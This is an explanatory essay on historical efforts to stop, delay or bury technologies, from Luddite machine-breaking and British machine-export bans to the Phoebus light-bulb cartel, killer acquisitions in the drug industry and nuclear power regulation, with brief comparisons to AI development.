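The Dutch restrictions count as a delay of about thirty years by the definitions used here, and the German ones as a delay of up to eighty years in the places that obeyed. Nobody stopped the loom across Europe. Each city could protect its weavers from machines inside its walls, but its merchants could still buy cheaper ribbon elsewhere, so a guild that got the loom banned risked losing the trade to a town that allowed it.

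### The Luddites and the British state

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many historians dispute the popular picture of them as people who hated technology. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who began the attacks, had worked for generations on stocking frames, a machine dating from 1589. They mostly broke the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy stockings. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of finished woollen cloth by hand, objected more directly to machinery. Gig mills, which raised the nap of the cloth, and shearing frames could replace most of them.

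Parliament banned gig mills in 1551, and in the early 1800s the croppers petitioned it to enforce the ban. Parliament instead suspended the law in 1803 and repealed it in 1809. Machine-breaking reached Yorkshire in 1812.

Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops into the affected counties. In January 1813 a special court at York had 17 men hanged. The attacks then died down, apart from a revival that ended in 1816, and mill owners kept installing the machines.

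In this case workers tried to stop a technology and the government prevented them. The state neither halted nor delayed it, although the attacks probably slowed some employers for a few years. The earlier statute was law for more than 250 years, but clothiers in parts of England openly used gig mills long before its repeal, so the time a ban stayed in law is a poor measure of how long it worked.

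Foreign competition was one reason the authorities supported the use of new machines. After riots against cotton machinery in 1779, magistrates in Lancashire resolved that destroying the machines would only transfer them to another country, and that a ban by Parliament would have the same effect. Parliament later found it hard to keep the machines from going abroad even without a ban on their use.

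### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

For about 150 years British law tried to keep the country's industrial technology at home. At first this meant keeping skilled workers from leaving, because an eighteenth-century technique existed largely in the hands of the people who practised it. Later Parliament added the machines. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, the main study of the policy, lists the statutes. These were the most important steps:

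| Year of the act | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1695 | Banned the export of stocking frames |
| 1718 | Banned the recruitment of skilled workers for foreign countries |
| 1749 | Raised the penalties and covered tools for making wool and silk |
| 1774–1782 | Covered machinery for cotton and linen, then for printing cloth |
| 1785–1786 | Covered tools for the metal trades, and equipment for paper, glass, pottery and leather |
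| 1799 | Applied the rules on recruiting workers to coal miners |
| 1824 | Allowed artisans to emigrate |
| 1843 | Ended the ban on exporting machinery |

These laws carried heavy penalties. Adam Smith, who attacked them in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), wrote that a recruiter faced a year in prison and a fine of £500 for each worker. An artisan abroad who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost his property in Britain and the right to inherit any, and legally became an alien.

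Foreign governments recruited British workers anyway. John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester who had supported the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French state for several decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he obtained details of English processes, collected samples and tools, and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France. Parliament responded with further acts, but *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between Britain and France, recounts how France kept acquiring British workers and machines.

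The most famous leak was through Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machinery. In 1789 he sailed for New York without telling his family, and by the end of 1790 he had rebuilt the machines from memory in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his sons turned the business into one of the largest engineering works in Europe.

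Customs officers had little chance of identifying such people. Jeremy quotes a letter that Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, sent his mother from Boston in 1817. American officials had asked Mearbeck whether he had sworn a false oath to get his tools out of England. He answered with a line of satirical verse blaming whoever had demanded the oath. The officials laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

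Smugglers also got machines out of Britain, although these were bulkier than the mechanics who emigrated. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a commentary on Jeremy's article, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. When smugglers can insure a cargo, they can pass the cost of an occasional seizure on to the buyer, so the ban works much like a tax on exports. The commentary also contrasts Britain's weak customs service with the agencies that enforce American controls on chip exports today. Britain did little better at catching offenders overseas. One exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

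Even good enforcement might not have kept knowledge of a machine in the country, because each person who left could teach others. If 200 mechanics who understood the machine tried to leave over ten years and officials stopped 95% of them, ten would still get through, and each could train more. An equally effective ban on grain exports would have stopped 95% of the exports.

British industry was also divided. Machine makers wanted foreign customers, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to deny machines to foreign competitors. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many industrialists objected that the bans limited their market and would push other countries to develop their own machinery. The second objection implies that a ban can speed up the growth of foreign rivals.

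In 1824, a parliamentary committee took evidence on the laws and Parliament lifted the ban on emigration. It left most of the restrictions on machinery in place, and from 1825 the Board of Trade granted licences to export particular machines. A mechanic could now legally move to France and build a spinning machine that customs officers would have seized if he had tried to ship it there. Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, however ingenious the officials were. After another inquiry in 1841, Parliament lifted the remaining controls in 1843.

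### How much did the British bans slow the spread?

The bans failed to keep the technology in Britain, so they did not halt its spread. It is harder to establish whether they delayed it. Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and Slater had it working in America 21 years later. But few Americans in those years had the skill to build or repair the machines, and a war interrupted trade, so the law was not the only obstacle. The economic historian Robert Allen has argued that wages in France were so low that the spinning jenny, a simpler machine that a carpenter could build, barely repaid its cost.

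Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region from 1770 to 1820, attributes the timing of the transfer to market forces, technical constraints, and efforts both to encourage and to discourage it. If the efforts to discourage it affected the timing, Britain's bans probably delayed the transfer, perhaps by some years for a given machine, though a more exact figure would be hard to defend.

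In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu, two economists later of Mechanize, ask whether regulation could stop AI from raising economic growth about tenfold. They find few precedents for regulating a technology that could multiply output, and suggest that the closest may be the machines of the Industrial Revolution and the invention of farming. Citing Jeremy, they write that Britain "failed to meaningfully slow the international diffusion" of its technologies, which they take as a sign of how hard it is to restrict anything so profitable. This is one reason they think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, though they accept that regulation might delay it.

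The case supports part of that argument. The machines were very valuable, a determined and unusually rich state tried for generations to contain them, and the incentive to evade the law was strong enough that the law failed. Erdil and Besiroglu go beyond the evidence when they say diffusion did not slow meaningfully, because a policy that cannot be enforced in the long run can still delay competitors by several years.

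The larger problem with the comparison is that Britain was trying to keep the machines from other countries, not to stop their use. Its own mill owners were installing them as fast as they could, so thousands of workers knew how to use them and foreign governments had something to copy. France and the United States, meanwhile, paid people to bring the machines over. The bans therefore tested only whether one country can keep a profitable technology from rivals that want it. None of these governments tried to stop the technology at home, alone or together, so the case does not show whether governments can do so.

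## Have companies bought up or buried inventions such as the long-lived light bulb?

Britain's export bans failed partly because thousands of workers knew how the machines worked. A company may find it easier to keep an invention out of use, since it can own the patent or most of the factories. In the best-known story of this kind, a cartel shortened the life of light bulbs. That part is true, but much of the rest is wrong or misleading. According to the story, a small firm in Ohio made bulbs that lasted for decades until General Electric (GE) bought the firm and closed it, and the cartel then forced manufacturers to sell bulbs that burned out after 1,000 hours.

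### The Shelby bulb

A bulb made by the Shelby Electric Company has hung in the fire department of Livermore, California, since 1901. It has burned for more than a million hours, according to Jamie Allen's *The Longest Lightbulb*. Allen suggests that such durable bulbs were bad for business, and says General Electric absorbed Shelby in 1914.

Investors in Shelby, Ohio, founded the Shelby Electric Company in 1896 to make a carbon-filament lamp designed by Adolphe Chaillet, a French engineer. Shelby Ohio History's *The Shelby Electric Company* reprints a local newspaper's claim from 1897 that the lamp was 20% more efficient than its rivals and lasted 30% longer. Such a lamp would have been good but not everlasting. The lamp historian Edward Covington points out in lampes-et-tubes.info's *Early Incandescent Lamps* that engineers then usually measured a lamp's light in only one direction, so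 it is hard to say now whether Chaillet's design was better.

The Livermore bulb is also an extreme case of survivorship bias. By 1902 the factory could make 10,000 lamps a day, so a few survivors are little evidence of how long the typical one lasted. The bulb now gives about as much light as a night light, and a dim filament lasts much longer than a bright one.

GE controlled Shelby well before 1914. In 1901 several small lamp makers combined to form the National Electric Lamp Company. According to Bright's *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (1949), GE put in $120,000 for a controlling share, while National presented itself to the public as a competitor. Shelby was still boasting of its independence in 1902, but National had a controlling interest in it by 1907. A local newspaper reported GE's open takeover on 19 March 1912. Manufacturing in the town ended in 1914 or 1915, which probably explains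 why the Shelby Museum of History's *The Shelby Electric Company* also dates the purchase to 1914.

So GE did secretly acquire a competitor, but there is little sign that it wanted to bury a long-lived bulb. The Shelby factory had switched to tungsten filaments. The tungsten lamps of 1907 gave 7.8 lumens (the standard unit of light output) per watt, more than twice as many as an ordinary carbon lamp. The museum says the small plant could not afford the new production methods. GE kept selling lamps under the Shelby name until 1925.

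### The Phoebus cartel

In 1924 the world's main lamp manufacturers signed an agreement to divide up the market, and they set up a company in Geneva called Phoebus to administer it. The members included Osram of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands, Tungsram of Hungary, the Compagnie des Lampes of France, Tokyo Electric and the leading British firms. GE never formally joined, but it helped arrange the agreement through a British subsidiary and owned shares in most of the members. Bright estimates that the cartel controlled 80 to 90% of Europe's lamp production until the Second World War.

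The cartel gave each member a territory and a sales quota, and set a standard life of 1,000 hours for household bulbs. Factories had to send samples regularly to a laboratory in Switzerland, and the cartel fined those whose bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the standard. Allen mentions a 1929 table of the fines in Swiss francs.

Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow* (1973), which features an immortal light bulb pursued by the Phoebus cartel, brought the story back to public attention. The Paris Review (2014) recounts how the media historian Markus Krajewski investigated whether the cartel had existed. He published his findings in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2014. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* quotes his main result, that the average life of the members' standard bulb fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 hours in 1933–34.

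Sources disagree about how long bulbs lasted before the cartel. Krajewski writes that a household bulb in 1924 could easily burn for 2,500 hours, but Electronic Design's *Now It Comes to Light* (2014), which summarises the same article, gives 1,500 to 2,000 hours as the previously common range. Bright reports that most American tungsten lamps for general lighting had a rated life of only 1,000 hours from 1911. The US Bureau of Standards, now NIST, described 1,000 hours of service as "normal" in a specification that appears to date from 1923. The cartel seems to have pushed European bulbs towards a life that Americans already accepted. The 1,800-hour figure for 1926 is the most useful starting point because it comes from the cartel's own tests.

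Phoebus began to weaken within about six years. GE's basic lamp patents expired between 1929 and 1933, and members' sales fell by more than 20% from 1930 to 1933. In Japan, more than 1,500 household workshops made small lamps for export, and the manufacturers' associations could not control them. The agreement was supposed to run until 1955, but it ended in 1940 because the war made cooperation impossible.

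### Did the cartel shorten bulbs to sell more of them?

Krajewski argues that it did. He found correspondence between factories and laboratories about how to make filaments fail sooner. Some members began selling bulbs designed for a higher voltage than their customers' supply, which made the bulbs last longer. Anton Philips complained to an executive at GE's international subsidiary that this was hurting the members' total sales, after all their efforts "to emerge from a period of long life lamps". Krajewski adds that the members looked for bright, short-lived bulbs and never for bright, long-lived ones.

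In 1951, Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission rejected the charge that Phoebus had shortened lamp lives to sell more lamps, on the grounds that any standard life has to be a compromise. In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*, it reported that manufacturers had designed ordinary lamps for an average life of at least 1,000 hours both before and after the agreement. The commission did criticize the industry in other respects. A minister's summary in Hansard (1951) lists price fixing, sales quotas and prices that had been "unduly high" before the war. But on lamp life, the commission heard only from the manufacturers, and it said that nobody had offered evidence against them.

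The two accounts conflict less than they seem. If 1,000 hours was a minimum before 1924, many bulbs would have lasted longer, and their average life could have been 1,800 hours. The cartel's fines turned the minimum into a target. This fits both the commission's design standard and the fall in average life that Krajewski describes.

American evidence supports Krajewski on motive. In *United States v. General Electric Co* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled that GE had broken antitrust law, partly through its dealings with Phoebus, and found that GE had mainly considered profit when setting how long its lamps lasted. Bright's clearest example is the torch bulb, which originally lasted as long as three batteries. GE wanted to cut its life to one battery. The battery makers agreed to two in 1925, without telling the public, and in 1933 GE added a line of bulbs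 that lasted for one. Users got a stronger beam, but Bright thinks the main purpose was to sell more bulbs.

### Why a longer-lived bulb gives less light

A filament glows because an electric current heats it. A hotter filament gives off more of its energy as visible light, but its tungsten also evaporates faster, until a thin spot breaks. Engineers describe the trade-off with approximate rules that relate each property of a bulb to the voltage *V* across it:

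- Light output is proportional to *V* to the power 3.4.
- Power consumption is proportional to *V* to the power 1.6.
- Life is proportional to *V* to the power −13.

Efficiency is light divided by power, so it is proportional to *V*^1.8. To raise a bulb's life from 1,000 to 2,500 hours, an engineer has to reduce the voltage to 2.5^(−1/13), or 93%, of its original value. Efficiency then falls to 0.93^1.8, or about 88%, a loss of 12%. Some handbooks put the exponent for life as high as 16, which would make the loss about 10%.

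Real bulbs fit these rules fairly well. GE cut the life of its 100-watt bulb from 1,000 to 750 hours in 1933, which should have raised its efficiency by about 4% under the rules. Bright's figures show a rise of 3.5%, from 14.4 to 14.9 lumens per watt. A bulb run at a lower temperature to last 2,000 hours should give 17% less light, and Lamptech, a website on lamp technology, gives a loss of 15 to 20%.

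The table compares two ways of getting the light of a standard 100-watt bulb for 2,500 hours. It uses approximate American prices from the mid-1930s, 20 cents for either kind of bulb and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

| | 1,000-hour bulbs | 2,500-hour bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed for the same light | 100 watts | 113.5 watts |
| Electricity used | 250 kWh | 284 kWh |
| Cost of electricity | $12.50 | $14.19 |
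| Cost of bulbs | $0.50 (2.5 bulbs) | $0.20 (1 bulb) |
| Total | $13.00 | $14.39 |

The customer with the long-lived bulb saves 30 cents on bulbs and pays $1.69 more for electricity. The long-lived bulb would be cheaper overall only if buying and changing a bulb cost more than about 23 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or $1.13 at these prices. The cheapest life would be about 340 hours. Bright likewise reports that a life much shorter than 1,000 hours would have been the cheapest in many installations, and that manufacturers chose a longer life to spare people frequent changes.

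Better designs did not remove the trade-off between light and life, because a manufacturer could use them to increase either one. Commercial Motor's *New Lamps for Old* (1935) announced a British range with a double-coiled filament that gave more light for the same current and still lasted 1,000 hours. In the United States, the same change raised the efficiency of the 100-watt bulb from 15.3 to 16.0 lumens per watt. By the rules above, GE could instead have made that bulb last more than a third longer. Krajewski is right that the companies consistently chose more light over longer life, but the opposite choice would have left most customers worse off.

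Some customers did need long-lived bulbs, for example above a staircase or where electricity was very cheap. GE refused to include them in its standard range, although railways and other large buyers could have them made to order. The cartel's fines took the choice away from European customers too. This restriction on what people could buy did real harm, but nobody buried an invention. Any competent lamp maker could produce a 2,500-hour bulb, and independent American firms sold long-life lamps. A commenter in the online discussion *Incandescent Light Bulb Lifetime* recalls that such bulbs were later easy to buy but few people bothered.

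### Killer acquisitions

Better evidence that companies bury inventions comes from the drug industry. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a drug already on sale in Europe and Canada. Questcor owned Acthar, the only drug of its kind on the American market, and had raised its price from $40 a vial in 2001 to tens of thousands of dollars. Other companies had wanted to develop Synacthen for American patients, but Questcor outbid them and did little to develop it. In 2017 its successor paid $100 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, and agreed to license Synacthen to another company.

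A company can have a sound financial reason to buy an invention and shelve it. Suppose an established drug earns its maker 100. A start-up could finish a rival drug at a further cost of 50 and earn 70 from it, which would cut the established drug's earnings to 40. The project is worth 20 to the start-up, but stopping it is worth 60 to the established company, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. If the buyer finished the new drug, the two drugs would earn 140 together, leaving 90 after the development cost, so it does better to shelve the project and keep earning 100.

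In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tried to measure how often companies buy up inventions to bury them. They followed about 16,000 drug projects that companies began between 1989 and 2010 and looked at what happened when another company bought the developer. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same condition in the same way.

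Many drug projects fail for scientific reasons, so a cancellation alone does not prove that the buyer meant to suppress the drug. The economists compared overlapping projects with other acquired projects. In a given year, development continued on 17.5% of the non-overlapping projects and 13.4% of the overlapping ones. If the gap consists of projects that the buyer never meant to continue, then 1 − 13.4/17.5, or 23.4%, of the overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7% of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions made up 0.227 × 0.234, or 5.3%, of the total. The estimate rose to 7.4% when the economists used projects that had not changed hands as the comparison.

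The pattern suggests that buyers wanted to avoid competition. Development dropped more when the buyer had few competitors and when its own patent had many years left. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify the competition authorities. The estimate is indirect, because nobody observed the buyers' intentions, and it implies that more than nine in ten acquisitions were not of this kind.

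### Shelved inventions and unused patents

A company can also shelve its own invention. In the early 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at the American telephone monopoly AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark found in the company's archives that managers had blocked its sale (*Suppressing Innovation*, 1993). The managers feared that customers would stop using the telephone for private or delicate business if they thought someone might record the call.

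AT&T delayed the answering machine in the United States for decades, but it could not suppress magnetic recording in general. A Danish engineer had demonstrated magnetic recording in the 1890s, and the German company AEG exhibited a tape recorder in 1935. American engineers brought German machines home after the war, and an American company was selling tape recorders by 1948. The answering machine took longer to spread because AT&T controlled what customers could connect to its network, until a regulator's ruling in 1968 loosened that control.

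Patent law leaves owners free to bury an invention. In 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could enforce a patent on a paper-bag machine that it had never used. Paola Giuri and colleagues surveyed the inventors of about 9,000 European patents for *Inventors and Invention Processes in Europe* (2007). About 36% of the patents were not in use, and owners held roughly half of those to block competitors. Many blocking patents protect a product that the owner does sell, so the survey doesn't show how many inventions were buried.

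A patent is a poor way to bury an invention permanently, because the owner has to publish a description of it and the exclusive right expires, now usually after 20 years. In the 1930s, Charles Pogue patented the most famous of the miraculous carburettors that oil companies supposedly bought up. Anyone can now read his patents and build the device without paying a royalty, but no car maker has found it worth doing. Courts can also end the exclusive right early. After the 1949 ruling against GE, *United States v. General Electric Co* (Forman, 1953) required the company, among other remedies, to give up its existing lamp patents to the public.

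### Patent secrecy orders

Governments suppress inventions too. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defence agency considers disclosure a danger to national security. The order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and breaking it can mean two years in prison. Official figures published by the Federation of American Scientists show 6,057 orders in force at the end of September 2022. The office imposes new orders on roughly a hundred of the some 600,000 applications it receives each year.

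The armed forces or their contractors may be using many of the inventions covered by the six thousand secrecy orders, and others may be worthless, so the number of orders overstates how many technologies were halted. But secrecy does affect innovation. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government made secret during the Second World War. He found that secrecy kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced later inventions that built on the secret ones. The affected companies moved their patenting into other fields.

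Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of encryption that lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reinvented it by 1977, and it became part of internet security.

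### When burying works, and whether it could work for AI

The owners who succeeded in suppressing an invention controlled something their competitors needed. Questcor had the only American rights to Synacthen, and AT&T had the telephone network. Phoebus had most of Europe's lamp factories and could test every member's product for cheating. The owners also benefited because few customers knew what they were missing. Suppression usually ended where the owner's control did, at a border or when a patent expired. A company that pays well for threatening start-ups also gives people a reason to found more of them.

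An AI company can keep its own model from the public, but this does not stop others from building one. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 and held it back, partly out of concern for safety and its reputation. Two of LaMDA's leading developers left that year to found their own chatbot company. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a public chatbot about ten weeks later. Google could not have stopped its competitors through secrecy, because its researchers had published the underlying method, the transformer, in 2017.

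No single owner could bury AI as a whole. Several companies are spending heavily to develop it, and a buyer would have to acquire all of them, plus any companies their former employees founded. A company might still bury a particular technique until someone else discovered it or an employee took it elsewhere. A group of leading developers could also agree on a limit, test one another's models and fine any developer whose model exceeded it, much as Phoebus did with bulbs. The group would need to include nearly every capable developer, and it might face the kind of antitrust case that GE lost.

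## Which civilian technologies has regulation held back, and at what cost?

Companies could suppress inventions only as far as their patents or factories reached, but a regulator's rules bind everyone in a country. Since about 1970, democracies have used such rules to restrain nuclear power, supersonic airliners and genetically modified crops. Scientific and medical institutions have also held back research on cooling the planet and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. All five had supporters who expected large benefits, but it is often doubtful whether the rules were what stopped them.

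### The cost of American reactors

Nuclear fuel is cheap, so 60 to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, according to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Analysts usually compare plants by their overnight cost, which is the cost of construction without interest, as if the plant were built in one night.

American reactors were getting cheaper in the mid-1960s, when their overnight cost was about $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, according to Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*. Plants begun in the late 1960s still cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, but IFP reports that those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke writes that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but that 150 to 200 months was routine for the same reactor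 types by the late 1970s.

Most technologies get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Engineers often describe this with a learning rate, the fraction by which unit cost falls each time the total number produced doubles. One standard guideline for reactors assumes a learning rate of 6%. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found a rate of −115%, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Over three doublings, a learning rate of 6% would cut the cost to 83% of its original level, while a rate of −115% would raise it about tenfold.

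Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs that Americans built most and found that the first plant was the cheapest in three of them, so the average does not hide a successful design.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that regulation and public opposition reduced the number of nuclear plants, which ended the normal fall in costs. With fewer orders, builders had less practice and engineers had fewer chances to try new designs. This cannot explain why costs began to rise, because they rose fastest while American companies were building dozens of reactors, but it better explains why they stayed high. Manufacturers stopped making nuclear-grade parts and experienced crews retired. IFP notes that when work began on two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, incorrectly placed reinforcing bars alone caused a six-month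 delay. Workers at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

### How much of the rise was due to regulation?

The number of official guides on how to design and build nuclear reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. In 1971, a court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had to apply a new environmental law much more thoroughly. Licensing stopped for two years while the commission rewrote its rules. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, reactors completed under the new rules took more than two years longer and cost about 25% more.

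In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing, responded with hundreds of new requirements. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares reactors finished before the accident with those that were under construction at the time and finished later. The median overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, was 2.8 times as high for the later group. Some of that gap arose because the projects still unfinished in 1979 included the slowest and most troubled ones.

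Many of the new rules applied to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out finished work. Even small changes became slow. When a pipe blocks a cable at an ordinary power station, a worker can usually reroute one of them. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, the crew had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing. This happened thousands of times.

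Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that the industry was in trouble before Three Mile Island, noting that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, after which growth fell by more than half, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Costs were also rising before the 1971 ruling. ANS's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report from March 1968 that found an increase of 15 to 20% in one year, partly because labour, materials and borrowing cost more for power stations of every kind.

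Koomey and colleagues also criticise the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest, a large part of what a utility pays. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $100, and the utility borrows an equal share of it at the end of each year of construction. The table shows what the utility owes when the plant opens.

| | Interest at 5% | Interest at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Built in 5 years | $111 | $127 |
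| Built in 12 years | $133 | $201 |

A longer build alone adds $22 to the cost and a higher interest rate alone adds $16, but together they add $90. American utilities faced both around 1980, when interest rates were exceptionally high. Nobody can divide the extra cost neatly between the regulators who caused delays and the central bank that raised rates, because each made the other's effect worse.

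Poor management contributed too. In a 1980 survey that IFP describes, construction workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools and another 8 because crews got in one another's way. One Florida reactor, St. Lucie 2, was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident but took only six years to build. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* puts its cost at $3,100 per kilowatt, while the most expensive plants of the period cost nearly $11,000. If a well-run project could be built that quickly and cheaply under the same national rules, the rules do not explain all of the overruns elsewhere.

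The most careful estimate of regulation's effect covers only the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interfering with work on site. IFP applies this figure to whole plants, but the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4% of the total. For the whole plant, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the rise in cost from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules and disorganisation both increased many of these costs.

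*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Inflation and interest rates affected both types of plant, so the difference suggests that opposition to nuclear power raised its construction costs, though states differ in many other ways.

Regulation was therefore a major cause of the rise in costs, but AI Impacts goes too far when it blames safety oversight for a tenfold increase. Orders would probably have slumped in the 1970s under any rules because demand was weak. Regulation deepened the slump and helped prolong it for decades, so it was only a partial cause in the American case.

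### France, Italy and Germany

The French government chose nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate. One state-owned utility ordered reactors in series. Pielke reports that reactors in the main early series took 65 to 90 months each to build, with modest cost increases. Nuclear plants now produce about 70% of French electricity.

French costs did rise, however. Koomey and colleagues argue that the official total of €73 billion leaves out €10 billion of engineering and start-up expenses and €23 billion of interest. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, concedes that each new French reactor class cost more than the one before. The latest class has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems. Of the seven countries that Lovering and colleagues studied, only South Korea's costs fell continuously, and those figures come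 from the country's own nuclear utility without an independent audit.

It is much clearer that political decisions stopped nuclear power in Italy. In 1987, a year after the explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. In Austria, voters narrowly refused in 1978 to let a finished plant start up, a decision that rising costs cannot explain.

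Germany decided in 2011 to close all its reactors and shut the last in April 2023. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites an estimate that closing the first half of the reactors added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The estimated benefit from avoiding accidents and waste was about $0.2 billion.

These halts were national, and the technology continued elsewhere. Italy imports some of its electricity from France. China has become the leading builder of reactors, and *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that recent Chinese plants took four to six years to build.

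### What the United States gave up

AI Impacts estimates the American loss by supposing that a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear power instead of coal. If nuclear electricity cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal power, the country would save $16 billion a year. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save little money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

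The $20 saving is the weakest part of the estimate, because it assumes that better regulation would let American companies build as cheaply as South Korean ones. If poor management and lack of practice explain much of the difference in cost, better regulation would save only part of that amount. The figure for deaths is more reliable, but it depends on which fuel the reactors would have replaced, and Americans have since closed many coal plants anyway.

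Most of the health benefit of nuclear power would have gone to people who breathed cleaner air, and utilities could not have charged them for it. Utilities also had little reason to fight for cheaper reactors, because state regulators let them pass their costs on to customers.

Producers of competing fuels had more to gain from limits on nuclear power. In a draft paper, Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil-fuel companies gave more to political campaigns after Chernobyl, and that politicians who received the money then voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power. The researchers also estimate that the decline in reactor building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, but they warn against taking the number literally. They could not put a value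 on the accidents that countries avoided by building fewer reactors.

### American reactor policy up to 2026

The United States is now trying to reverse the policy. Congress passed a law to speed up licensing in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the main proposal, which is 553 pages long. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies rely on safety tests already done for the Department of Energy or the military. A second rule sets deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. Most of these hearings often took several years but should now end in about a year, according to the commission's announcement in *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026).

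The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is issuing permits faster. In September 2026 it approved construction of a small reactor in Tennessee (World Nuclear News, 2026, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*), and in November it approved four reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. Martucci (2026) reports in *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* that the Texas review took less than 18 months, but Dow does not expect to decide whether to build before 2028. Costs also remain high (Young, 2026, *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*).

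Part of the demand comes from AI companies that want electricity for data centres. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises the loosening of nuclear rules on their behalf, and argues that reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop, too long to meet the demand these companies forecast for 2028. If American reactors stay expensive after several have gone through the new policy's faster process, this will be evidence against the view that regulation was the main obstacle, but not conclusive evidence, because many of the older safety requirements for the plants themselves remain.

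### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the US government tested the public's tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for about six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over American land.

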